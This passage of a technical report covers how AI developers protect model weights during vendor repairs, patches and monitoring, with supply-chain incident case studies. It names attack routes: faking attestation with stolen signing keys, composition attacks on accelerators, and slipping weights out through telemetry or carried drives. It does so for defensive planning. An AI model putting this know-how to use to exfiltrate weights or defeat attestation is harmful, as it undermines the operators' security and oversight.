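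An operator can measure how well it reviews recorded sessions. The simplest measure is the share of sessions that a reviewer opened within, say, a week. A reviewer can open a recording and still miss a violation, so the operator should also plant test sessions in which a trusted engineer breaks a rule harmlessly, for example by trying to copy a dummy checkpoint. If reviewers notice 12 of 20 tests, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Reviewers should not know which sessions are tests, and the tests should resemble real repairs. A developer that rents its machines could ask its provider for the same figures before relying on the provider's logs.

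### Secrets inside the log

A complete recording of a repair can contain passwords, encryption keys, network layouts and pieces of a checkpoint. The central log store then describes the whole cluster in detail, and might be more useful to a spy than any single server. NIST warns that logs can also reveal personal information, especially if they record what people type, and tells organisations to consult lawyers before recording sessions.

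The safest way to protect secrets is to keep them out of the log. A broker that hides the administrator password from the engineer also keeps it out of the recording. Software can redact other secrets before the recording is stored, but it will miss some and may remove details an investigator needs. For sessions on systems that hold weights, the operator could keep an encrypted original that two people must agree to open, and give reviewers a redacted copy. Reviewers should be able to read the log but not change it, and vendors should see only the records of their own work.

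An operator that deletes its logs too soon may lose the evidence of a break-in it discovers months later, but keeping every recording for years gives a thief more to steal. Guo and colleagues encourage different retention periods depending on how sensitive and useful the data is. For example, an operator could keep full recordings for a year and the short record of who did what for much longer.

After this deletion, the operator can still verify the rest of the hash chain if it keeps the old recording's hash, because under the formula above each chain value depends on the entry's hash and not directly on its text. Someone who obtains the hash of a short, predictable entry, such as "engineer restarted controller 7", could discover the text by hashing likely sentences until one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, keeping the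 number secret and deleting it along with the entry.

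## Keeping model weights out of reach during repairs

A log may show that a technician copied a checkpoint, but only after the technician has taken the weights. Operators can rely less on catching thieves if no machine holds readable weights when a technician reaches it. In an ordinary repair, this depends mostly on doing the steps in the right order. Chip makers and cloud companies have also built systems that keep data unreadable to administrators while machines are running, but these systems protect less well against someone who can open the case.

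### From failure back to service

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a training server starts reporting memory errors, and the supplier's technician has to replace its board. Part of the model is in the accelerators' memory, and the local drives hold pieces of recent checkpoints.

Before the repair, the operator has the scheduler stop assigning jobs to the server and continues the training run on a spare. The run may not have to go back to the last checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method, dynamic replay, in which the surviving servers recompute only the part of a training step that the fault destroyed.

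Next, the operator withdraws the server's keys. If the operator encrypts its checkpoints and drives, a separate key service can give each server the keys it needs at start-up. Staff block this server from getting keys and revoke the certificates that identify it to the storage system. Otherwise, if the server restarted during the repair, it could load the weights again with the technician standing beside it.

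Staff then stop any remaining programs, clear the accelerators' memory, erase the keys to the local drives and cut the power. At the network switch, they disable the server's ports, including the separate port for its BMC, because the BMC starts running as soon as power returns. If the technician needs the BMC for tests, staff can connect it to an isolated network with only this server and a test laptop.

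The technician comes in only after this, with an escort. The operator should supply the laptop, the test drives and anything else that can store data, because a vendor's laptop used at many customer sites could carry malware in as well as data out. If only the vendor has the right diagnostic equipment, staff can inspect it beforehand, connect it only to the isolated server, and keep or erase its storage afterwards. After the technician replaces the board, the escort records both serial numbers and locks the old board away.

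Staff restart the server on the isolated network and check its attestation. They compare the reported firmware with the approved versions (the next section covers approval) and the new accelerator's identity with the delivery record. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters that use the Kubernetes scheduling software, checks the evidence from the processor and the accelerators together in one report, so a genuine accelerator in an altered server would fail the check. Attestation cannot rule out an extra device attached to the board, so staff should also compare photographs of the open case from before and after the repair.

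Before the server gets real work, staff test it under full load with random numbers in place of the weights. These put a similar strain on the hardware and are worthless to a thief. If the server fails, the technician can try again, and the server doesn't need clearing again because the weights have not been reloaded. If it passes, staff reconnect it to the cluster, the key service accepts it again, and the scheduler assigns it work.

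### When the server won't shut down normally

A server that has frozen, or whose BMC no longer responds, cannot run commands to clear its memory or erase its drives. Staff can still revoke its keys at the key service and disable its ports at the switch, because both steps happen on other machines. They should never skip either step. The table lists substitutes for the steps that depend on the broken server.

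| Step the fault prevents | What staff can do instead | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the job's latest state | Restart from the last checkpoint on other servers | Lost computing time, but no exposure of weights |
| Clearing memory | Cut the power and wait several minutes before opening the case | Traces of data can survive briefly without power |
| Erasing the drives | Remove them and lock them away before the technician arrives | Data is readable if the drive's encryption was off or badly set up |
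| Reading the server's own logs | Save the logs of the switch, scheduler and key service | Tampering may pass for an ordinary fault |

Waiting to repair a server causes almost no disruption if a spare has taken over its work. Removing the drives is harder when the manufacturer's warranty forbids customers to open the case, so the support contract should let them do it. An attacker might cause a fault to get a technician into the building, so staff should be more suspicious of a server whose failure they cannot explain.

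Some faults disappear when the power goes off, so the vendor may ask to examine the machine while it is running. Staff can try to reproduce the fault with random weights. If it appears only in the real job, the operator's own engineers can run the diagnostic commands, check the results and pass them on. Letting the vendor's engineer work on the live machine exposes the weights, so the operator should allow it only for someone it would trust with them.

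### Which parts can retain data

Drives and many small chips keep their data when the power is off, unlike accelerator memory and ordinary memory modules. An operator can ask the maker for a statement of volatility, which lists each component that stores data and shows whether it keeps that data without power. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* recommends these statements but warns that vendors may describe the details differently.

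| Part | What may remain after power-off | Before the part leaves the site |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Checkpoints, logs and keys | Destroy it, or purge it if it works and the stakes are lower |
| Accelerator board | Firmware and settings | Confirm that nothing else on it keeps data |
| Memory module | Normally nothing, after a short wait | Leave it without power |
| Motherboard and BMC | Firmware, event logs and passwords | Reset it and change the passwords it held |
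| Network card or switch | Addresses, settings and sometimes login keys | Reset it and replace the keys |

A 16-megabyte firmware chip could store less than 0.002% of a one-terabyte model, but a modern encryption key takes up only 32 bytes. The main danger is therefore that a returned motherboard contains a key or password that still works. Changing these secrets after the repair protects the operator even if the reset failed to erase them.

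### Erasing, destroying or returning a part

NIST's guidance on erasing storage is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. NIST defines "sanitization" as making the data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort.

The July draft describes three methods. "Clearing" a drive means overwriting or resetting it through its normal interface, which protects against simple recovery attempts. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, but usually leaves the drive usable. "Destroying" it makes both recovery and reuse impossible. NIST lists nation-states among the attackers with laboratory capability. Developers of frontier models worry about nation-states most, so clearing alone is too weak for drives that held weights.

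Clearing a solid-state drive by overwriting it can miss data, because the drive keeps spare capacity that users can't address. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but offers only 900 to the user, so overwriting everything the user can reach could leave old data in the other 124. NIST advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times. Commands built into the drive can reach the hidden areas, but the operator has to trust that the maker implemented them properly.

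Cryptographic erase is the fastest way to purge a drive. If the drive has encrypted everything ever written to it, deleting the key makes the data unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. This fails if somebody turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup. A developer that rents cloud servers may have no alternative, because it cannot reach the physical drives. It should control the keys itself so that it does not depend on the provider to delete them.

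According to its announcement, the final revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* gives more attention to trust in vendors' erase functions and clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. For the technical details of other sanitization methods, it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to specifications from the US National Security Agency or another approved source.

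A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, and overwriting does not work on damaged storage. NIST notes that destruction may then be the only option. Shredding is the familiar method, but each fragment can hold more data as drives become denser. The July draft advises against shredding or pulverising except for the least sensitive data. It also lists melting, burning and disintegration. Degaussing, which erases magnetic drives with a strong magnetic field, does not reliably erase flash memory.

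Warranties make model weights harder to protect because the supplier usually expects the failed part back. NIST considers a part to be under the owner's control if it is maintained on the owner's site under the owner's supervision, or sent away for repair under a contract that specifically protects the data's confidentiality. It does not consider a part exchanged under warranty to be under the owner's control. Georgia Technology Authority's *Media Sanitization*, a standard for that US state's agencies, requires an acceptable method of clearing or purging storage returned to a vendor under a lease or warranty.

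An operator should be stricter than NIST about off-site repairs of drives that held weights. A confidentiality clause lets the operator sue after a leak, but it does not prevent a spy at the repair firm from reading the drive. The operator can instead buy a warranty that lets it keep failed drives, then destroy them on site. For example, a cluster of 12,500 servers with eight drives each has 100,000 drives. If 1% fail each year and keeping each one costs $1,000, the policy costs $1 million a year, a tiny expense for a cluster of that size.

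Destroying failed accelerators is harder to justify. If the operator of the same cluster destroyed 1,000 a year, each worth $30,000 under warranty, it would give up $30 million, and the supplier would lose the chance to learn why they failed. Returning them is reasonable if the maker's documents show that no component on the board retains working data without power, and if the board has been unpowered long enough for that data to clear. An operator that suspects tampering should keep the board for its own investigation.

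NIST recommends a certificate for each sanitised item that records its serial number, the method, the tool and the person who checked the result. It warns that these certificates cannot show whether every drive reached the place where drives are destroyed, so an operator has to compare them with the repair records. If technicians removed 40 drives last month and there are only 39 certificates, somebody has to find out what happened to the other drive.

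### Encrypted weights and keys that depend on attestation

Confidential computing can protect weights while a machine is running. The hardware creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's administrators cannot read. On Intel and AMD processors, this can be a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs inside a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.

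NVIDIA's accelerators can extend this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on servers with Intel processors. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its connection to the processor and the links between accelerators. The processor and the accelerator each produce attestation evidence, and the accelerator releases the session keys only after this evidence passes the checks. The protection covers the weights, users' prompts and the model's answers.

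The developer can store the weights encrypted and keep the key in a service that the cloud company does not control. When a server starts, its protected virtual machine sends attestation evidence to this service. The service compares the evidence with a list of approved hardware, firmware and software, and sends the key only if everything matches. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

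A cloud company engineer repairing the host's operating system would then see only encrypted data, even with full administrative rights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that people can also change an accelerator's configuration through the BMC. If an engineer used the BMC to switch off confidential mode, attestation should fail at the next start and the server would get no key. The engineer could still stop the server from working.

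Confidential computing does not protect model weights from people and programs inside the virtual machine. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the accelerator, and has full rights to configure the accelerator. A vendor whose serving software runs there can therefore read the weights. This makes confidential computing much more useful against a cloud company's administrators than against a software vendor that the developer has let into the virtual machine.

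Joining the processor and the accelerator in one protected system also gives attackers more places to look for flaws. The study lists memory transfers, memory clearing and fault reporting among the paths that need protection. It also cites earlier work on weaknesses in NVIDIA chips, including leaks through electromagnetic emissions and poor separation between users of a shared accelerator. That work typically assumed that the attacker and victim shared an environment with direct access to the chip, which is less likely on a cluster reserved for one developer.

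Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves without depending on the server's processor. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still rely on a protected environment on the processor. Under the SL5 draft, weights would reach the accelerator encrypted, and only it could decrypt them. It would also encrypt results before the rest of the server could read them. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor.

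Even such an accelerator could leak data through the programs it is allowed to run. An attacker who controls the server might combine several approved operations into a sequence that sends weights out, which the draft calls a composition attack. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One proposal is to have the accelerator's firmware accept operations only in an approved order, and another is to merge them into larger programs that the operator has already checked. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either would work for training. They also warn that chipmakers must design in security features before manufacturing starts, so developers have to ask for them years ahead.

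### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Confidential computing products mainly protect against software attacks and dishonest administrators. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand, exclude physical attacks. The threat model in *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for proving facts about large models, excludes interception of data on memory connections, physical swapping of accelerators, and attacks that only stop the service. Repair technicians swap accelerators as part of their work, so a design that doesn't cover dishonest swaps needs other controls during repairs.

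In four projects, researchers defeated protections on Intel or AMD processors by interfering with a server's memory hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing technology, lists *BadRAM*, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2025, and *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail*, which appeared there in 2026. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites the fourth, *WireTap*, which covers an older Intel technology. AMD released a firmware fix for *BadRAM*. Intel and AMD said the later physical attacks fell outside their products' threat models.

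*TEE.fail* is the most worrying of these for model weights because the researchers recovered keys that processors use to sign their attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and a developer's key service might then send that machine the decryption key for the weights. The paper also showed that such a key could undermine NVIDIA's protection for accelerators, which relies on evidence from the processor.

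Confidential computing is useful despite these results. The attacks need access to the hardware, at least at some stage, so an engineer working remotely from another country could not carry them out alone. An operator still shouldn't drop the escort or leave weights in a server just because its memory is encrypted. A server with no power and no valid keys has little to steal, but a dishonest technician could leave behind a device that starts working once the weights are back. Checking the case before the server returns to service is therefore as important as clearing the server before the repair.

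The SL5 draft also calls for accelerators that detect tampering and may respond by erasing sensitive data. It requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. An operator could inspect replacement boards before installing them and take apart a random sample of repaired machines, since it could not X-ray every server after every repair.

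Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine is running but not the building it is in. *Proof of Cloud* proposes providing evidence that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. This would help a key service reject a genuine server that had been moved to a site without guards or escorts.

### Systems without an administrator login

Some operators have removed the administrator login, so a vendor's engineer cannot steal or misuse it. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has done this with its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its virtual machines. AWS says that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of commands. Each command requires authorisation and is logged, and none gives access to customers' data.

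AWS hired NCC Group, a security company, to review the design. NCC Group reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would compromise these claims. The review is useful evidence about the design, but it cannot show that every host in every data centre matches it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff see users' data, even during an outage. Staff receive only measurements and log entries that Apple defined in advance. Apple publishes the server software for outside inspection, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose attestation matches a published version. Apple offers up to $1 million to researchers who find the most serious flaws.

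Apple designed the system to keep users' requests private, and it doesn't claim the same protection for its models' weights. A developer could still use the same approach for weights, since staff can't copy a checkpoint from a server they can't log in to. The main drawback is that faults are harder to diagnose. Engineers have to decide in advance which measurements they will need, and if these don't explain a fault, they may have to erase the server or remove it for physical repair. That is acceptable for one server among thousands, but riskier for a storage system that the whole cluster depends on.

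Removing the login also gives more power to whoever writes the software. An engineer who cannot read a server's memory directly might make the next version of the software write the contents to a log. Approval by several people and outside inspection make this harder. Neither design can rule out a physical attack by a technician. Apple therefore photographs server components and seals the servers before they go into service, which should make later tampering easier to notice.

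### Weight enclaves and a limit on outgoing data

The SL5 draft assumes that some of these protections will fail. It places every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the developer's protected network. Each enclave must be in a single building and cannot connect directly to another enclave. Other systems, including those for most experiments, stay outside and exchange only limited data with the enclave.

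Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, even if an undetected attacker fully controls every server inside. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The second column of times assumes that the attacker first compresses the model to a quarter of its size, which loses some quality.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes after compression |
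|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

A limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data gives guards and monitoring software several days to detect the theft, while 10 gigabits gives them almost no time. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure, but they say it should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. At about 254 kilobits a second, copying one terabyte would take a year. That limit would still allow nearly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to leave each second, at four bytes per token.

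Eight thousand tokens a second might be too few for a company whose researchers and AI agents all use the model. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combining many results inside the enclave and sending out a summary. The approach depends on the model being much larger than the outputs people need, so it would protect a small model poorly.

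The limit also changes how vendors diagnose faults. Sending out a full copy of the memory from eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each would take about two weeks at 10 megabits a second and would use up the whole allowance. Vendors would have to examine the copy inside the enclave or work from a short summary.

A technician who carries out a drive avoids the limit. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, so guards will sometimes see staff leave with drives for legitimate reasons. A record of each transfer should therefore list the drive's serial number and who approved the transfer, and the encryption key should travel separately.

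The device that enforces the limit will also need repairs, and its vendor could remove the limit while fixing something else. The operator should disconnect the enclave's outgoing link during this work. Before reconnecting it, staff should send harmless data through the repaired device as fast as they can and confirm that the limit holds. NIST's text in the draft already requires the organisation to test whether data can escape, at intervals it chooses.

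### Cooling and power contractors

Encryption and bandwidth limits protect the weights but don't stop a cooling or power contractor from shutting down the machines. Most of these contractors don't need to log in to the cluster, so the operator can put pumps, chillers and power equipment on a separate network with no route to servers or storage.

Within that network, the operator can limit how much damage one person can do. A contractor who services one chiller should not be able to change the settings of the others. The controls should reject dangerous values, such as a coolant temperature above the accelerators' limit, and a separate safety device should work even if someone has changed the control software. Before work starts, one of the operator's engineers should confirm that the backup unit can carry the load, because many outages begin when someone switches off the only working unit.

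Saving a checkpoint just before planned work, such as a contractor opening a valve, also limits the loss from a sudden stop to a few minutes of training. If a training run only saves its state every two and a quarter hours, as the Korean cluster did, a sudden stop destroys a little over an hour of work on average, or about 112,500 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs.

Before planned work on coolant pipes inside a rack, the operator can withdraw the keys of every machine in the rack, as it would for a server repair. In a serious leak, cutting the rack's power is the right first step because it limits the electrical damage and empties the memory. If contractors can work from outside the rack, locked doors and covers over unused ports are usually enough.

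Electrical contractors could also learn something about the computing from the power lines, because a machine's electricity use varies with its work. The SL5 draft requires protected areas to have equipment that smooths out these variations. It does not specify how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression when several protected areas share them, so a fault or an attack on one shared system could still shut down every area that depends on it.

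## Patches, firmware and other code that vendors supply

An operator that has removed every vendor login may still run vendors' code on every machine. When the storage vendor from the earlier example sends a patch, the patched software keeps all its existing rights, which may include reading unencrypted checkpoints. Nobody logs in, so the access broker has no session to record and an escort has no screen to watch. One update can also reach every server in the cluster, rather than the single controller an engineer reaches in a remote session. Installing an update therefore gives the vendor maintenance access, and the operator should approve, test and record each update like any other maintenance job.

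### From the vendor to the live system

The operator's staff first download the patch to a separate machine and check its signature. The vendor has calculated a hash of the file and signed the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this file. Staff need to get the public key by a different route from the patch, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website can also replace the key beside it.

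A valid signature doesn't prove that the code is safe. An attacker may have stolen the vendor's signing key, or inserted malicious code into the build system before the vendor signed the result. The vendor may also have signed code that contains an accidental flaw.

The origin check covers how the vendor made the file. A build system can issue a signed statement of which source code it used and which process published the result, and the operator compares that statement with the vendor's normal procedure. If the vendor shares its source code, staff can also build the program themselves to see whether they get the same file.

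Staff then install the patch on an isolated machine that holds no real weights. They compare the machine's files, settings and running programs before and after, and run the same load test as after a repair. If a storage patch tries to contact an unfamiliar address, they reject it. Malicious code can pass these checks by staying inactive until a certain date or until it is running on a large cluster.

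Next, the patch goes to a small group of live servers that includes every hardware model and type of job. If a fault appears on a random 1% of servers, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. Staff compare the group's crashes, training speed, numerical errors and outgoing traffic with those of unpatched servers. They should set the limits for stopping the rollout before it starts, because people who want to finish it will find excuses for bad results.

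If the results are good, the operator patches the remaining servers in growing batches, and software halts the rollout if a limit is crossed. Batches aren't possible for a component the whole cluster shares, such as a central switch, but the operator can patch the standby unit first and run on that for a few days.

Rollback means returning to the previous version, and the operator should try it on the test machine before needing it. A patch that has converted stored data to a new format may be impossible to reverse without a backup. The old version also still contains any flaw the patch fixed. Attackers sometimes install an old, properly signed version to exploit such flaws, so some devices refuse older firmware. On those devices, the operator can't roll back a bad update. Rollback also can't recover model weights that the new version has already sent out.

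### When the signing key is at risk

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March, the automated process that signs its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The process had access to the signing certificate, which an attacker could have used to make a fake program appear to come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attacker probably didn't obtain the certificate, but the company treated it as stolen.

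OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The process used a floating tag, a label that can be moved to different code, instead of a hash that identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages.

In May, malware in another library, TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company had been rolling out a minimum package age since the Axios incident, but these two devices didn't have it yet.

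OpenAI found no evidence of misuse in either case. Both times it gave users about a month to update before fully revoking the old certificate, because revoking it immediately could have blocked genuine applications. A firmware supplier would have a harder choice, since customers might need months to move thousands of servers to a new key.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and its makers also offer it as a gateway. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of software packages.

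The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. According to Datadog Security Labs, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026. Trivy's normal release system then distributed that version, so a check of its origin might well have accepted it.

LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), giving the company's account in *Security Townhall Updates*, report that every build step shared one environment, where permanent passwords for publishing releases were stored. So Trivy, which needed only to read code, could also read the passwords.

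On 24 March, the attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM began issuing evidence of how it published its releases only after the attack. If it had done so earlier, an origin check could have caught these uploads.

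Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and reports more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts the normal rate for all versions at about 1,700. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

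The number of organisations harmed is unknown. One automated system can download a package many times, so the 119,000 downloads came from far fewer organisations. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports a count by the security company CloudSEK, based on files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes CloudSEK's totals as potential exposure, "not a victim count".

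Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, confirmed that it was among the victims. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) describes a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor confirmed neither figure. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (TechRepublic, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with the company. The reported losses concern training data and project details, not model weights, but if a developer's key-management service had run the same code, the developer could have lost the keys to its checkpoints.

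Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. Fixing the version alone is weak protection, though, because someone who stole a project's credentials could add a new file to an old release. PyPI announced in July that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). Recording each file's hash as well as its version protects the operator even without PyPI's rule.

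Waiting to install new releases also helps. PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore packages less than three days old, and even one day would have been enough here. It would also have been enough for telnyx, another package that the same campaign compromised, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. If everybody waited, detection would be slower, because fewer users would be installing new packages and reporting malware. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first after 79 minutes, and some of those users had presumably installed it. But detection would not stop, because researchers also scan new packages without installing them for real work.

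### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A vendor's honest mistake can spread faster than most attacks. CrowdStrike's security software monitors computers for break-ins, and on Windows part of it runs inside the core of the operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules. The software tried to read 21 values where only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million devices, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals.

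A signature check would not have stopped the faulty file, because it came from CrowdStrike. The company tested such files automatically, but a bug in the test let this one through. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but not on rule files, which went to everyone at once. A trial on a few hundred machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike later promised to release rule files in stages and let customers control the timing.

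Recovery was slow because many machines crashed before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. At 15 minutes per server, repairing the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster this way would take 3,125 hours of work, though staff could automate much of it through the BMCs. Operators should therefore ask each vendor to list everything it can change remotely, including rule files and settings, and should roll out all such changes in stages.

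### Firmware and BMCs

Firmware is harder to check than other software because it runs beneath the operating system. Security programs on a server rely on firmware for information about the hardware, so altered firmware can go undetected. It is also harder to remove, because a server's startup firmware is usually stored on a motherboard chip and remains there when the drives are wiped or replaced. Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres, and list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers among the parts that contain firmware.

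The BMC makes the problem worse because it can install firmware on the rest of the server. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who takes over a BMC may be able to plant code in the startup firmware. The BMC weaknesses they list include leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and memory errors.

In March 2025, AMI, which supplies BMC software to several server makers, fixed a flaw that let an attacker take control without a valid login. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Operators couldn't always install AMI's fix directly, because each server maker first had to build and test its own version.

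In September 2025, Supermicro, a maker of AI servers, published fixes for two flaws in how its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) checked firmware signatures. Someone with administrator access to a BMC could have installed altered firmware that passed the check. One of the flaws made it possible to bypass a fix from that January. Operators should therefore also check firmware signatures on a separate machine before sending the file to the BMC.

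FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by an American think tank, points out that buyers have less leverage because few companies make AI hardware. An accelerator's firmware normally comes only from its maker. Even a very large customer may be unable to hurry a supplier, as when Meta waited a year for a network-card fix.

FAI recommends treating the management plane as a highest-sensitivity network, vetting firmware providers and isolating the BMCs. Isolation is the most useful of these measures while operators wait for a fix, because most attackers can't exploit a BMC they can't reach. Operators should also keep approved copies of all firmware and a tool that writes directly to the chip, in case a failed update leaves the BMC unable to start. Attestation after an update can confirm that the approved version is running, but it can't reveal malicious code that the supplier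 put into that version.

Equipment from a second supplier can limit the harm done by a vendor's code. For links between sites, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one received a malicious update, the other would still encrypt the traffic. The operator should never update both on the same day.

### Monitoring agents that report to the vendor

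Many vendors install a monitoring agent, a program that runs continuously and sends measurements to the vendor. Unlike the AI agents discussed earlier, it usually follows fixed rules. A vendor that monitors thousands of customers' machines can spot a failing batch of parts before any one customer could, and can often diagnose a fault without asking for a login. But the agent also gives the vendor standing access in both directions, because it sends data out and may receive updates or commands.

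Even the temperature and power readings that baseboard management controllers (BMCs) record could show a vendor when a training run starts, stops or fails. Crash reports are riskier because they may contain pieces of memory, including weights or passwords.

The volume of data can also hide theft. If each of 12,500 servers sends one kilobyte a second, the total is about 1.1 terabytes a day, more than twice the size of the half-terabyte model in the first section. A malicious agent that used 1% of that traffic could send out the whole model in about 46 days.

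The operator can avoid most of this by having agents report to a collector it controls. The collector keeps only the agreed measurements, averages them over several minutes and forwards the averages to the vendor. It discards free text and memory contents, and nothing the vendor sends back reaches the servers. Sending one kilobyte of averages per server every five minutes would reduce the daily total to 3.6 gigabytes. Rules for outgoing traffic should name exact addresses, because the LiteLLM malware used an address that a hurried reviewer could have mistaken for the company's own.

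Without full data, the vendor loses some ability to diagnose rare faults and may refuse to honour a support contract. The operator should agree with the vendor on what data it will share before buying the equipment. If diagnosing a fault requires more data, staff can approve a single export, as they would approve a remote session.

### Installing at once or waiting

Testing a patch takes time, during which attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. A simple formula compares the risks:

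Expected loss = h × d × E + p × B

Here h is the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw on this system, d is the delay in days, and E is the loss if that happens. The chance that the update is still faulty or malicious when the operator installs it is p, and B is the loss from a bad update. Waiting increases the first term and reduces the second.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a break-in would cost $50 million and a bad update $20 million. The chance of a bad update is 0.5% without testing, 0.2% after one day of testing and 0.1% after a week.

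| Daily chance of exploitation | Install at once | Test for 1 day | Test for 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100,000 | $40,500 | **$23,500** |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | **$45,000** | $55,000 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | **$90,000** | $370,000 |
| 0.2% | **$100,000** | $140,000 | $720,000 |

If the daily chance of exploitation is below about 0.007%, the operator should test the patch for a week. Between that and 0.12%, it should test for one day, and above 0.12% it should install the patch immediately. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed loss from a bad update. If a malicious update could steal the weights, adding $50 million to the loss, the upper threshold would rise to 0.3%.

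The operator can also lower the daily chance. Suppose the chance is 0.2% for a flaw in the BMC software, and cutting off access to the BMC network reduces it to 0.02%. A day of testing then has an expected loss of $50,000, half that of installing the patch at once. The same reasoning is the strongest argument for slower patching on an air-gapped network, where outsiders have few ways to reach a flaw.

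Estimating the daily chance is the hard part. Attackers have become faster. The security company Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018–19 and 5 days for 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that about 32% of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were disclosed. Guo and Tomlinson say the average has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they give no unit, so that figure is of little use.

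These statistics cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws are never exploited, so a 5-day average doesn't mean that every unpatched server will be attacked within a week. But with an average that short, a week of testing is usually too long once CISA or a vendor confirms active attacks on a flaw that outsiders can reach.

According to PyPI, two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. That is reasonable if someone other than the vendor has confirmed the flaw, but an attacker who controls a vendor's account can label any update an urgent fix.

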